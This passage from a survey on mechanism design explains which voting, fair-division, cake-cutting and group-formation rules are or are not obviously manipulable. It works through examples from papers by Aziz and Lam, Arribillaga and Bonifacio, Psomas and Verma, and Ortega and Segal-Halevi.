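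Regret-free truth-telling excludes every lie that improves the worst case, but not every lie that improves only the best case. If an agent gets the worst outcome that honesty can give her, and some lie has a better worst case, she knows that the lie would have given her a better outcome whatever the others reported. But suppose a rule for two voters elects b unless voter 1 ranks b last, in which case voter 2 chooses between a and c. If voter 1 prefers a to b and b to c, honesty gets her b. Ranking b last would have got her a or c, but she can't infer from b's victory which it would have been, so she has no regrets. The lie is still an obvious manipulation, because it raises her best case from b to a.

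This rule is inefficient, since it can elect b when both voters prefer a. Efficient voting rules always satisfy the best-case condition, so regret-free truth-telling does imply NOM for them.

### Immunity to dominating manipulations

In *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011) call a lie a dominating manipulation if, given what the voter knows, it sometimes helps the voter and never hurts. A voting rule is immune if no voter has a dominating manipulation.

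Immunity is more demanding when voters know more about the other ballots. If they know all the other ballots, immunity is the same as strategy-proofness, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. If they know nothing about them, many common rules are immune, including the Borda rule, under which an alternative earns a point from each ballot for every alternative ranked below it. In *It's Not All Black and White*, Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025) study the cases in between by counting how many other agents' reports a manipulator must know before she has a safe and profitable lie. For example, she must know all the other bids in an auction where the winner pays the average of the two highest bids.

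When agents know nothing about the others' reports, regret-free truth-telling implies immunity, because an agent with a lie that never hurts would regret her honesty whenever the lie would have helped. Hartman and colleagues mistakenly write that this implication doesn't hold. They also compare immunity without information with NOM and state that neither implies the other, which two examples confirm. Aziz and Lam remark instead that immunity without information is weaker than NOM.

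The Boston mechanism with three pupils and three one-seat schools is immune because no lie is both safe and profitable. A pupil who doesn't rank her favourite school first may lose a seat there that she would have won by being honest, and swapping her second and third choices never helps. The mechanism is still obviously manipulable, because Dana's lie of ranking B first is an obvious manipulation.

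For the opposite case, take three voters and three alternatives. If voters 2 and 3 have the same favourite, the rule elects it. If they disagree, it elects whichever of their two favourites voter 1 ranks lower. Voter 1 always does best by reversing her true ranking, which gives her a better outcome than voting truthfully whenever the other two disagree. The rule is efficient, because the winner is always somebody's favourite, and it has no dictator. It is also not obviously manipulable, because all three alternatives remain possible whatever ballot any one voter casts.

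## Does the weaker test escape the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in voting?

The weaker test does escape the theorem, which implies that an efficient rule for three or more alternatives is strategy-proof only if it is dictatorial. Plurality is efficient and non-dictatorial, and it is not obviously manipulable when there are at least three voters. Aziz and Lam, who were the first to apply Troyan and Morrill's test to voting, found that most familiar rules pass it.

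### When nobody has a veto

A voter has a veto if she can cast a ballot that stops some alternative from winning, whatever the others report, even though the rule could otherwise elect it. If no voter has a veto, every alternative that the rule can elect can still win whichever ballot a voter casts. Her best and worst possible outcomes are therefore the same whether she lies or tells the truth, so the rule is not obviously manipulable.

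A quick way to show that a rule has no vetoes is to check that an alternative always wins if all voters but one rank it first. The remaining voter then can't exclude anything, because the others might all agree on it. Aziz and Lam call such rules almost unanimous. With three or more voters, all but one of them make a majority, and this is enough for several well-known rules:

- Under plurality, the alternative gets at least two votes and any rival gets at most one.
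- Condorcet-consistent rules elect the alternative that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote, if there is one. An alternative that a majority ranks first beats all the others.
- The single transferable vote, when it fills a single seat, repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and passes its ballots on to their next choices. An alternative with a majority of first places never has the fewest.

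The second item covers a large family, since Condorcet consistency leaves open what happens when no alternative beats all the others.

With only two voters, plurality fails the test. Suppose they choose among a, b and c, and ties go to the earliest in the alphabet. A voter who votes for a is certain to get a, because it wins every tie. If she prefers c to a and a to b, an honest vote for c may elect b, which beats c in a tie. Voting for a improves her worst case from b to a.

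Some rules have no vetoes even though they are not almost unanimous. One is the Borda rule with three voters and four alternatives, where the places on a ballot are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If two voters put d in first place and a in second, while the third puts a first and d last, then a wins with seven points to d's six. But the first two voters could have elected d by ranking a lower. If the third voter's ballot is a, b, c, d, for example, they can both submit d, c, b, a, which gives d six points, c five, b four and a three.

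Replies of this kind work for every scoring rule in which the gap in points between one place and the next is positive and never grows down the ballot. Aziz and Lam prove that such rules are not obviously manipulable with three or more voters. They include the Borda rule and the Dowdall rule, used in Nauru, which gives one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. Both rules are efficient, because an alternative that everybody prefers to another always gets more points.

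A scoring rule can have obvious manipulations if the gaps between consecutive scores grow toward the bottom of the ranking. Scores of 6, 5, 4 and 0 allow them when there are three voters, because one voter can sometimes keep an alternative from winning by ranking it last. The problem disappears in larger electorates, because any scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second becomes almost unanimous once there are enough voters. Eight voters are enough for these scores.

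### When voters can reject too few candidates

Under k-approval, each voter gives one point to each of her k favourite alternatives and none to the rest. With m alternatives, this amounts to rejecting the m − k she likes least, and the alternative with the fewest rejections wins. The rule is called plurality when k is 1 and anti-plurality when k is m − 1, in which case each voter rejects one alternative.

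Suppose three judges award a prize to one of five candidates, a to e. Each judge rejects one candidate, so at least two candidates are not rejected, and the first of these in the alphabet wins. One judge likes b best, then c, d, a and e. If she votes honestly, she rejects e, but she considers rejecting a instead.

| Candidates the other two judges reject | Winner if she rejects e | Winner if she rejects a | Effect of the lie on her |
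|---|---|---|---|
| a, with or without another | b or c | the same | none |
| neither a nor b | a | b | better |
| b, but neither a nor c | a | c | better |
| b and c | a | d | better |

The winner may be a, b or c if she is honest, and b, c or d if she lies. The lie improves her worst case from a to d, so it is an obvious manipulation. It also never hurts her, which makes it much more tempting than Dana's lie under the Boston mechanism. Candidate e can't win even if she approves of e, so rejecting e honestly achieves nothing. Aziz and Lam describe a similar case, where a prize committee breaks ties in favour of the oldest candidate. A member who prefers someone else can reject the oldest candidate and approve a younger one who has no chance.

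A fourth judge would remove the problem. If our judge rejected a, the other three could reject b, c and d, leaving only e, her last choice, without a rejection. Lying would then have a worse worst case than telling the truth.

Aziz and Lam prove that with n voters and m alternatives, both at least three, k-approval with a fixed tie-break is obviously manipulable if and only if

n ≤ (m − 2)/(m − k).

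The voters cast n(m − k) rejections in total, so the condition holds exactly when at least two alternatives are certain to receive no rejections. With five alternatives and one rejection per voter, it holds for three voters but not for four. It never holds under plurality, because each voter rejects all but one alternative.

The manipulation depends on a predictable tie-break. If a lottery breaks ties and gives each tied candidate some chance of winning, and we count each of them as a possible outcome, then no scoring rule is obviously manipulable. In the example, e could then win whenever our judge did not reject e.

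With a fixed tie-break and k of at least 2, k-approval isn't efficient anyway. If all three judges had our judge's ranking and voted honestly, a would win, although they all prefer b, c and d to a. Since everybody's favourite can lose such a tie, a lie may even improve a voter's best case. However, Aziz and Lam show that under any scoring rule, a voter whose preferences allow an obvious manipulation of the best case can also obviously manipulate the worst case.

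### How many voters have an obvious manipulation?

A rule fails the test if even one ranking allows an obvious manipulation, so we learn little from a failure about how many voters have such a ranking. In the prize example, a judge has an obvious manipulation only if she ranks e last and doesn't rank d second to last, which is true of 18 of the 120 possible rankings, or 15 per cent.

Aziz and Lam estimated this share for larger cases by generating a million random rankings and checking each for an obvious manipulation under k-approval. They only had to consider one voter's ranking at a time, because the best and worst cases already account for every way the others might vote. With three voters and 26 candidates, they obtained the following shares.

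| Candidates each voter rejects | Rankings with an obvious manipulation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 6 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |
| 8 | 29% |
| 9 | 0% |

The share drops to zero at nine rejections each because the three voters then cast 27 rejections, more than the 24 the theorem allows. For a given number of rejections, the share rises with the number of candidates. In the experiments with three voters and 21 to 30 candidates, it reached 95 per cent. The share falls as more people vote. With 15 candidates and one rejection each, a calculation like the one for the prize example gives 55 per cent for three voters, 6 per cent for 13 and zero for 14 or more.

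So where k-approval fails the test, it can fail for nearly everybody. But these are small committees with long lists of candidates, and real rankings aren't random. The shares could be quite different if, for example, the judges tend to like the candidates whom the tie-break favours.

Obvious manipulations of k-approval are also easy to compute. One can find the best and worst outcomes of a ballot by fixing it and checking, for each candidate, whether the other voters acting together could make that candidate win. Under k-approval, a simple method does this quickly, even for large elections. The computational difficulty that protects some rules against manipulation therefore does not protect k-approval against obvious manipulation.

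### Harmless vetoes

A rule can give voters vetoes and still pass the weaker test. Arribillaga and Bonifacio give the example of a rule that keeps the status quo unless all voters rank the same alternative first, so every voter can veto any change. If a voter whose favourite is x votes honestly, her option set is {x, status quo}. Ranking another alternative first removes x from this set and may add something she likes less.

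They separate harmless vetoes from harmful ones by studying tops-only rules, which use only the voters' first choices. They assume that every alternative wins under some profile. A voter's veto over x is strong if her ballot excludes x exactly when it doesn't rank x first. They prove that a tops-only rule is not obviously manipulable if and only if every veto is strong.

To see why a veto that isn't strong causes trouble, suppose a voter can exclude x by putting y first, but x remains possible if she puts z first. Consider a voter in her position whose true favourite is z and who likes x least. Since the rule ignores everything below the top of her ballot, x is still possible if she is honest, and it is her worst outcome. Putting y first excludes x, so it is an obvious manipulation. (A veto can also fail to be strong because putting x itself first excludes x. As x must be able to win somehow,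 some ballot with another alternative on top leaves it possible, and the same argument applies.)

If all vetoes are strong, the possible outcomes of an honest ballot are the voter's favourite and every alternative she cannot veto. Lying can change this set only by replacing her favourite with another alternative, so it cannot improve either the best or the worst possible outcome.

*Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) describes an efficient rule that fails this condition. Three voters choose among a, b and c. If anybody votes for b, it wins. Otherwise, whichever of a and c has more votes wins. A voter who prefers a to b and b to c may end up with c if she votes honestly, but she can guarantee b by voting for it. The veto over c isn't strong, because a vote for b excludes c but a vote for a doesn't.

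Efficiency restricts even strong vetoes. Arribillaga and Bonifacio show that an efficient tops-only rule is not obviously manipulable if and only if all vetoes are strong and either a single voter holds all of them or they all concern the same alternative. Suppose instead that voter 1 had a strong veto over x and voter 2 had one over a different alternative, y. Let voter 1 rank y first and x second, and let everybody else rank x first and y second. Efficiency requires x or y to win. But voter 1 excludes x because she doesn't rank it first, and voter 2 excludes y for the same reason, so neither can win.

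A dictatorship is the extreme case of a single voter with vetoes. In an example of the other case, at least three partners in a firm choose between several new offices and closing down. They close down only if all of them rank that first. Otherwise, the office with the most votes wins, with a fixed order for ties. Each partner can veto closing down by ranking an office first. Nobody can veto an office, because all the other partners might vote for it. The rule is efficient, treats the partners alike and is not obviously manipulable.

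Other rules that pass are much closer to dictatorship. Arribillaga and colleagues describe one for three or more voters in which a designated voter decides unless all the others agree on a different alternative. The rule is efficient, and because it gives nobody a veto, no voter has an obvious manipulation.

### Median rules when preferences are not single-peaked

The median rule stops being strategy-proof once some voters' preferences aren't single-peaked, like those of the neighbour who wanted the bus stop either outside her door or as far away as possible. Arribillaga and Bonifacio ask which median rules are still not obviously manipulable when voters can have any preferences.

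These rules add n − 1 fixed ballots, the same in every election, to the n votes and elect the median of all 2n − 1 numbers. With three voters and alternatives 1 to 5, for example, fixed ballots at 1 and 5 cancel out, so the middle vote wins.

Suppose both fixed ballots are at 3 instead. The outcome then moves away from 3 only if all three voters want to move it in the same direction, and it moves only as far as the most moderate voter wants. The following outcomes are possible after each vote.

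| Her vote | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5 |

A voter who, like the neighbour, wants alternative 1 or else something as far from it as possible ranks 1 first, then 5, 4, 3 and 2. If she votes for 1 and both of the others vote for 2, the outcome is 2. If she votes for 3, she is sure to get 3, which she prefers to 2. The rule is therefore obviously manipulable. A voter with single-peaked preferences and a peak at 1 has no reason to vote for 3, because 3 is already the worst she can get by voting honestly.

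The problem is alternative 2, which lies between the end of the scale and the nearest fixed ballot. A vote for 3 excludes it but a vote for 1 doesn't, so the veto isn't strong. If the fixed ballots move to 2 and 4, no alternative lies between them and the ends, and voters can veto only 1 and 5. Each of these wins only if everybody votes for it, so a vote for any other alternative excludes it. Both vetoes are therefore strong, and the rule passes the weaker test. In general, a median rule is not obviously manipulable if and only if its lowest fixed ballot is at one of the two lowest alternatives and its highest is at one of the two highest.

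When the alternatives form a continuous interval, such as all points along a road, the two outermost fixed ballots must be exactly at the ends, because otherwise there would be points between an end and the nearest fixed ballot.

If all the fixed ballots are at the two ends, the outcome is always some voter's favourite, so the rule is efficient whatever the voters' preferences. With five voters and four fixed ballots, an even split selects the median vote. Three at the bottom and one at the top select the second-lowest vote, and the reverse selects the second-highest. All three rules pass. Putting all four at the bottom selects the lowest vote, and that rule fails because any voter can exclude all the alternatives above some point by voting for that point.

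Arribillaga and Bonifacio also cover generalised median rules, which may give some voters more influence than others. A non-dictatorial rule of this type passes the weaker test if and only if no single voter can keep the outcome more than one place away from an end that everyone else votes for. If one voter votes for the highest alternative and all the others vote for the lowest, one of the two lowest must win, and the same applies at the other end.

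### Electing several members at once

Sometimes voters choose a set of objects, as when a club decides which candidates to admit. The alternatives are then every possible set of new members, including the empty set. Under voting by quota, each member names the set she likes best, and a candidate is admitted if enough members include that candidate to meet a quota, which may differ between candidates.

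These rules are strategy-proof when preferences are separable, meaning that whether a voter wants a candidate doesn't depend on who else gets in. When voters can have any preferences, Arribillaga and Bonifacio show that voting by quota with n voters is not obviously manipulable if and only if every quota is between 2 and n − 1.

With quotas in this range, no member can admit or block a candidate alone, so any n − 1 members can bring about any set of candidates by all naming it.

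With a quota of 1, any member can admit a candidate by naming them, and so can veto every set that leaves that candidate out. Suppose a club uses this quota for two candidates, Xavier and Yasmin, and one member would prefer to admit nobody. She would accept Yasmin alone or both candidates, but her worst outcome is Xavier alone. If she honestly names the empty set, the others may admit only Xavier. Naming Yasmin instead guarantees that Yasmin gets in, which rules out the worst outcome and is therefore an obvious manipulation. A quota of n creates the reverse problem, because each member can then keep a candidate out.

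The result extends to voting by committees, where the rule specifies, for each candidate, which groups of members have enough joint support to admit that candidate. If no member is a dictator, the rule passes the weaker test if and only if no member can admit or block any candidate alone.

Arribillaga and Bonifacio call the result for quotas rather surprising, because quotas of 1 and n do better by several other standards. One of these standards compares the sets of preferences for which a voter could ever gain by lying. Yoshimura explains that these extreme quotas restrict what the other voters can bring about, so fewer kinds of voter ever have a reason to lie. The same restriction creates the vetoes that make some of the remaining lies obvious.

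Voting by quota is not dictatorial, but it doesn't guarantee efficiency. If three members each name a different one of three candidates and every quota is two votes, the club admits nobody, which may be the outcome all three members like least.

### Differences among the rules that pass

So many voting rules pass the test that it rarely helps to choose between them. Three other measures do distinguish them, though they don't always rank the same rules highest.

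Yoshimura applies a measure introduced by Hartman and colleagues in 2025 to tops-only rules. It counts how many other ballots a voter must know before she can lie safely and profitably. Under voting by quota, the number for each candidate is the smaller of q and n − q + 1, where q is the candidate's quota, and the number for the rule is the lowest among the candidates. Voting by quota is not obviously manipulable exactly when the rule's number is at least two. In a club of nine, a quota of 2 for every candidate gives two ballots and a quota of 5 gives five, so the majority quota is much safer by this measure, although neither rule is obviously manipulable. The rule under which b wins with a single vote also requires knowledge of two ballots, the most that any rule in a broad class of tops-only rules for three voters can achieve, but it is obviously manipulable. A voter who lies to guarantee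 b loses her favourite if both of the others vote for a.

In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) compare lying with finding like-minded people to vote. They ask how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would always get her a result at least as good as her best lie. With 101 voters and five candidates, the answer is 3 for the Borda rule, 50 for plurality and 100 for the single transferable vote. None of these three rules is obviously manipulable, but a lie can be worth far more votes under plurality and the single transferable vote than under Borda. For anti-plurality, no number of extra ballots is enough.

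Ikeda strengthens the worst-case half of the test. Whenever the other ballots would give an honest voter her worst possible outcome, she must not be able to get a better one against those ballots by lying. Plurality fails because voter 3 in the earlier election could avoid her worst outcome by voting for b. The Borda and Dowdall rules also fail.

Anti-plurality with a fixed tie-break does better. It satisfies Ikeda's condition if and only if there are at least 2m − 1 voters for m candidates. With five candidates, it is obviously manipulable for three voters, passes Troyan and Morrill's test with four or more, and passes Ikeda's with nine or more. When there are nine voters, the other eight can reject each of the four candidates a voter prefers to her last choice twice, so her last choice wins even though she rejects it. No other ballot would have helped her, because rejecting her last choice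 is already the most she can do against it. But anti-plurality is inefficient, and it is among the worst rules by the measure that counts extra ballots.

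## Can cakes and indivisible goods be shared fairly and efficiently?

When people divide goods, each cares only about her own share, so a rule can be efficient and still give one person everything. A good rule must therefore also be fair. No strategy-proof rule is both efficient and fair, whether people are dividing indivisible items or a cake that can be cut anywhere. In both settings, however, some efficient and fair rules are not obviously manipulable.

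### What strategy-proofness costs when items are indivisible

Suppose a family divides the contents of a house without using money, and values are additive, meaning that each person values a bundle at the sum of their values for its items. Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, recall that the only efficient strategy-proof rule in this setting is a serial dictatorship. One person takes everything she wants, a second takes everything he wants from the rest, and so on. If the first person places some value on every item, nobody else gets anything.

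The natural standard of fairness is envy-freeness, under which nobody prefers another person's bundle to her own. No rule can guarantee it for indivisible goods, because two people may want the same single item. Envy-freeness up to one good, or EF1, is a weaker standard that a rule can always meet. It allows one person to envy another only if removing some single item from the other's bundle would end the envy.

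Suppose Gail and Hugo share four items and both value them as follows.

| Car | Piano | Desk | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 35 | 20 | 7 |

If Gail gets the car and the desk, she has 58 and Hugo has 42. He envies her, but without the car her bundle would be worth only 20 to him, so the division is EF1. If Gail gets the car and the piano, Hugo has 27. Even without the car, Gail would have the piano, which he values at 35, so this division isn't EF1.

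*Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) explains that, with additive values, the division that maximises the product of people's totals is always both EF1 and efficient. But no strategy-proof rule that hands out every item without randomness is always EF1, even for two people. *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* (2025) gives a broader version of this result, in which truthfulness for two people is incompatible with any non-trivial notion of fairness.

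Psomas and Verma examine several familiar rules and then construct a new one.

| Rule | Efficient | EF1 | Not obviously manipulable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | yes | no | yes |
| Taking turns | no | yes | yes |
| Largest sum of values | yes | no | yes, with three or more people and a suitable tie-break |
| Largest product of values | yes | yes | no |
| Their construction, applied to an efficient EF1 algorithm | yes | yes | yes |

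### Taking turns

Under the round-robin rule, people report their values and then take turns in a fixed order, each receiving the remaining item she reported as most valuable. The rule is EF1. If Hugo picks second, he may envy Gail's first pick. But if we ignore that pick, he chooses before her in every round, so he prefers his items to the rest of hers.

Round-robin isn't strategy-proof. Suppose Gail has the values above and picks first, while Hugo likes the piano best, then the desk, the car and the lamp. If Gail is honest, she takes the car, Hugo takes the piano, and she then takes the desk, for a total of 58. If she claims to like the piano best, she takes it, Hugo takes the desk, and she then takes the car, which raises her total to 73. But if Hugo likes the car best, the same lie leaves her with the piano and the desk, worth 55.

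None of Gail's lies is an obvious manipulation. If she is honest, her worst outcome is 58, which she gets when Hugo shares her ranking, and picking in a different order would not get her more in that case. Her best outcome is the car and the piano, the two items she values most. Psomas and Verma extend this argument to any number of people and items.

But the outcome can be inefficient. Suppose Hugo values the car at 70, the piano at 20, the desk at 8 and the lamp at 2. Honest picking gives him the piano and the lamp, worth 22. If he took the car and Gail took everything else, he would have 70 and she would have 62 instead of 58.

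Psomas and Verma also show that a lottery designed by Aziz is not obviously manipulable when people compare expected values. Nobody envies anyone else's expected share, and every division the lottery can produce is EF1.

### Maximising a sum, a minimum or a product

To maximise the sum of values, a rule gives each item to the person who reports the highest value for it. Researchers usually scale each person's values to add up to 1, so that nobody can win everything by reporting huge values.

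With two people, this rule always fails the test. Suppose there are two items, and the tie-break gives Gail the first when both people claim to value only that item. Her true values are 0.7 and 0.3. If she is honest and Hugo reports 0.8 and 0.2, she gets only the second item. If she claims to value the first item at 1, she is certain to get it, which raises her worst case from at most 0.3 to 0.7.

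With three or more people, Psomas and Verma find a tie-break under which the rule passes. Whatever Gail reports, one person can win her favourite item while another outbids her on all the rest, so her worst case is always to get nothing. At best she gets everything except the item she values least, and she can get this by being honest if everybody else wants only that item. (The person whom the tie-break favours most may get everything, but honesty allows that too.)

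This gives an efficient rule without a dictator, but it can be very unfair. Suppose Gail values four items at 0.25 each. Hugo values two of them at 0.3 and the other two at 0.2, and Ida has the opposite values. Hugo and Ida get two items each and Gail gets nothing, so the allocation isn't EF1.

Without the scaling, the rule passes the test for any number of people, but passing gives very little protection against lying. If Gail multiplies all her values by a thousand, she wins every item she would have won honestly, and often others too. The lie never hurts her, so it is safe in the sense of Hartman and colleagues. But it isn't obvious, because it changes neither her worst case, in which the others outbid her on everything, nor her best case, in which they want nothing.

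Another rule maximises the smallest total value that anyone receives. Suppose Gail values four items at 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Hugo wants only the third, and Ida's values are 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 and 0. Hugo has to get the third item, and Ida then needs both of the first two to reach 0.1, so Gail gets only the fourth if she reports honestly. If she instead claims that the fourth item is worthless and the others are worth a third each, she is certain to get at least one of the first three, because the rule gives as many people as possible something they value. The lie raises her worst case from 0.1 to 0.3, so the rule is obviously manipulable.

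Maximising the product also fails, although it is both efficient and EF1. Psomas and Verma use these values:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gail | 3.9 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Hugo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ida | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hugo has to get item 2, and only Gail values item 3. If Ida gets items 1 and 4, the product is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. Moving item 1 to Gail would reduce it to 5.9, and moving item 4 to her would reduce it to 5.8. So if Gail is honest, she gets only item 3, which is worth 2 to her.

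If she reports 2, 2, 1 and 1 instead, item 3 appears to be worth a sixth of her total value rather than about a fifth, and the rule gives her item 4 as well. Psomas and Verma prove that after this report she always gets item 1, item 2 or at least two items, so her worst case is at least 2.9. The minimum rule and the product rule also both fail for two people.

### Making a fair and efficient rule pass

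Psomas and Verma's main result is a method for turning any algorithm that always finds an EF1 division into a mechanism that is EF1 and not obviously manipulable. The mechanism is also efficient if the algorithm is. The algorithm must give people only items they value and leave over only items that nobody values.

The method starts by listing the items that each person wants, meaning those she values above zero.

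1. If no two people want the same item, they all get everything they want.
2. If every overlap involves one particular person, the others get everything they want and she gets what remains, provided that this is EF1. If only two people's lists overlap, the one who values the shared items less gets what remains.
3. In all other cases, the mechanism uses the original algorithm.

Afterwards, it takes away any items that are worthless to the people who hold them.

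Whatever Gail reports, the possible outcomes are now exactly the divisions that are EF1 by her reported values and waste nothing. Any of these divisions can occur if each of the others wants only the items they receive in it.

A lie also can't improve Gail's worst case. Take the worst division she may face if she is honest. If it is also EF1 by her false values, the lie can lead to it too. If it isn't, find the person, say Hugo, whose bundle looks best by her false values after one item is removed. Let Gail and Hugo swap bundles, except that Hugo keeps the item in his old bundle that Gail truly values most. She is no better off by her true values, because the old division was EF1 by those values. The new division is EF1 by her false values, so the lie can lead to it. In both cases, the lie can leave her no better off than her honest worst case.

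Her best case can't improve either. If the others want nothing, an honest Gail gets everything she wants.

We can apply the method to the product rule in the example above. If Gail reports honestly, she still gets item 3, because Hugo and Ida get everything they want. But if she reports 2, 2, 1 and 1, she no longer gets item 4 as well, since the same division is EF1 by those values. The lie may leave her with only item 4, worth 0.9 to her, if one of the others wants only item 1 and the other wants items 2 and 3.

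Psomas and Verma also apply the method to an algorithm by Garg and Murhekar. The resulting mechanism is EF1 and not obviously manipulable. It is also efficient in a stronger sense, in that nobody could gain without hurting somebody else even if people could split the items. For some values, no lottery can add envy-freeness in expected shares to these properties.

The method relies on people considering it possible that others have no use for some items. If everybody values every item at least slightly, the mechanism returns the original algorithm's division. So if Gail knew that the others valued every item, her lie under the product rule would still improve her worst case.

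### Dividing a cake with leftmost leaves

In cake-cutting, the cake stands for anything that people can divide at any point, such as land. Everybody wants as much of it as possible, unlike in the division problem with single-peaked preferences that Arribillaga and Bonifacio study. A procedure is proportional if answering honestly guarantees each of n people a piece worth at least 1/n of the whole cake to her.

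In *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting*, Ortega and Segal-Halevi cite a 2015 theorem by Brânzei and Miltersen about procedures that ask people to cut pieces of a given value or to evaluate pieces. Any such procedure that is deterministic and strategy-proof is dictatorial when there are two people and leaves somebody with no cake when there are three or more.

Ortega and Segal-Halevi show that a procedure called leftmost leaves is both proportional and not obviously manipulable. It works like this:

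1. All n people simultaneously mark the point where the cake to the left is worth 1/n of the whole to them.
2. The person with the leftmost mark takes the piece up to that mark and leaves.
3. The others do the same with the remaining cake, each marking off an equal share of it by her own values. With two people left, for example, each marks off half.
4. The last person gets whatever remains.

Suppose Gail, Hugo and Ida share a cake 60 centimetres long, and Gail values every centimetre equally. She marks the cake at 20 centimetres, Hugo at 12 and Ida at 30, so Hugo leaves with the first 12 centimetres. Gail then marks 36, the midpoint of what remains, and Ida marks 40. Gail leaves with 24 centimetres, which is 40 per cent of the cake, and Ida gets the rest.

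The procedure is proportional because an honest participant always gets a piece she values at 1/n of the cake or more. If her mark is leftmost in the first round, her piece is worth exactly 1/n to her. If somebody else leaves first, she values that person's piece at no more than 1/n. The remaining cake is then worth at least (n − 1)/n to her, so an equal share of it among the n − 1 people left is worth at least 1/n. The same argument applies in every later round.

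Lying can't improve this worst case. If Gail marks too far left, she may have to leave with a piece worth less than 1/n. If she marks too far right, somebody else may take a piece that ends between her true mark and her false one. That piece is worth more than 1/n to her, so an equal share of the rest is worth less than 1/n, and the others can keep taking such pieces until she is left with less than 1/n. Lying can't improve the best case either, since an honest Gail gets almost the whole cake if the others leave with slivers.

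Leftmost leaves is fair but not efficient. Suppose Gail shares the cake with Hugo alone, and he cares only about the last 10 centimetres. She marks the cake at 30 centimetres and takes the left half. He gets the right half, including 20 centimetres that she values and he does not.

### Why the moving knife fails

Leftmost leaves is based on a procedure that Dubins and Spanier described in 1961. A knife moves across the cake from left to right until somebody stops it. That person takes the piece to the left of the knife, and the others continue. If everybody is honest, the two procedures give the same result.

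Ortega and Segal-Halevi nevertheless find that the moving knife is obviously manipulable. Suppose Gail and Hugo share the cake and the knife reaches the point that Gail considers halfway. If she stops it, she gets exactly half. If she waits, she might get almost everything by stopping it just before the end, so waiting improves her best case. If she had to mark a point in advance instead, marking her true halfway point could also get her almost everything, because Hugo might mark a point near the left end. With the moving knife, she already knows that he didn't stop it there, so she can't get more than half by being honest.

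*On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* proves the opposite, that the moving knife is not obviously manipulable, and acknowledges the disagreement in a footnote. The two results seem to differ because they compare outcomes at different times. Before the knife starts, honesty guarantees Gail half the cake and may get her almost all of it, so no other plan has a better worst case or best case. The comparison changes only once the knife reaches her halfway point.

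Ortega and Segal-Halevi compare the cases from the start in their formal definition, but partway through in their argument about the moving knife. Archbold and his co-authors later gave a definition that applies the test at every step, which supports Ortega and Segal-Halevi's conclusion about the moving knife. Leftmost leaves passes under both definitions, and people lie less often under it than under some older procedures.

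Cut-and-choose, where one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece, fails non-obvious manipulability even if we compare outcomes from the start of the procedure. A cutter who divides the cake equally by her own values gets exactly half. If she cuts unequally, she gets more than half whenever the other person picks the piece the cutter likes less.

The exact questions matter too. Suppose five people use leftmost leaves, but in every round they are asked to mark off a fifth of the original cake instead of an equal share of what remains. Someone who values all parts equally sees the first person leave with a tenth of the cake. If she answers honestly in the next round, she may leave with a piece worth 0.2 of the whole cake. If she instead marks off a quarter of what remains, and keeps marking equal shares in later rounds, she is certain of at least 0.225.

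### A fair and efficient way to divide a cake

Ortega and Segal-Halevi prove that if people can report their values for every part of the cake at once, the rule that chooses the division with the largest product of people's values for their own shares is envy-free, efficient and not obviously manipulable.

The worst-case argument relies on this rule being proportional, which means an honest Gail always gets at least 1/n. If she lies, the others may all report her true values. Each of them must then get at least 1/n by those values, which leaves at most 1/n for her. The best-case argument relies on efficiency. If the others want only a sliver of the cake, an honest Gail gets almost everything.

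The worst-case argument does not work for indivisible items, because no rule can always give everyone 1/n of their total value. In the four-item example, Gail reported honestly and got only about a fifth of her total value, which is less than a third.

The product rule may also give people disconnected pieces, which is a serious drawback if the cake represents land. Any rule that is both efficient and envy-free must sometimes do this. Ortega and Segal-Halevi leave open whether a rule that isn't obviously manipulable can be envy-free and always give connected pieces.

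### Forming groups

Other researchers have applied the test to dividing people into groups, such as project teams. They aim to maximise the sum of everybody's satisfaction, which ensures efficiency but not fairness.

In *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games* (Ferraioli, Fomenko and Varricchio, 2025), each person gives every other person a positive or negative score. In an additively separable game, a person's satisfaction is the sum of her scores for the others in her group. In a fractional game, it is that sum divided by the size of the group. A mechanism is optimal if it always maximises total satisfaction, and a c-approximation if the best possible total is never more than c times the total it achieves.

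Strategy-proof mechanisms can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total, even for two people. But Ferraioli and colleagues prove that every optimal mechanism is not obviously manipulable when scores can be any numbers. With two people, Gail and Hugo, an optimal mechanism puts them together if their scores for each other add up to more than zero and separates them if the sum is negative. Whatever Gail reports, Hugo may report a score high enough to bring them together or low enough to keep them apart, so no lie is an obvious manipulation. With more people, the others' reports can similarly place Gail in any group.

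Agents can still gain by exaggerating. If Gail's true score for Hugo is −1, she can report −10. This helps her whenever his score for her is between 1 and 10, and it never hurts her. Ferraioli and colleagues use a lie of this kind to prove that no mechanism without safe manipulations can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best total, so the improvement over strategy-proofness depends on tolerating such lies.

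When scores must lie between −1 and 1, an optimal mechanism may be obviously manipulable because of how it breaks ties. Suppose it separates Gail and Hugo whenever their scores cancel out and hers is −1. If her true score is −0.5, she can ensure that they are never together by reporting −1. There is always another optimal mechanism that is not obviously manipulable. It treats two sets of reports alike if every pair's combined score is the same in both, or differs only by a common scaling factor.

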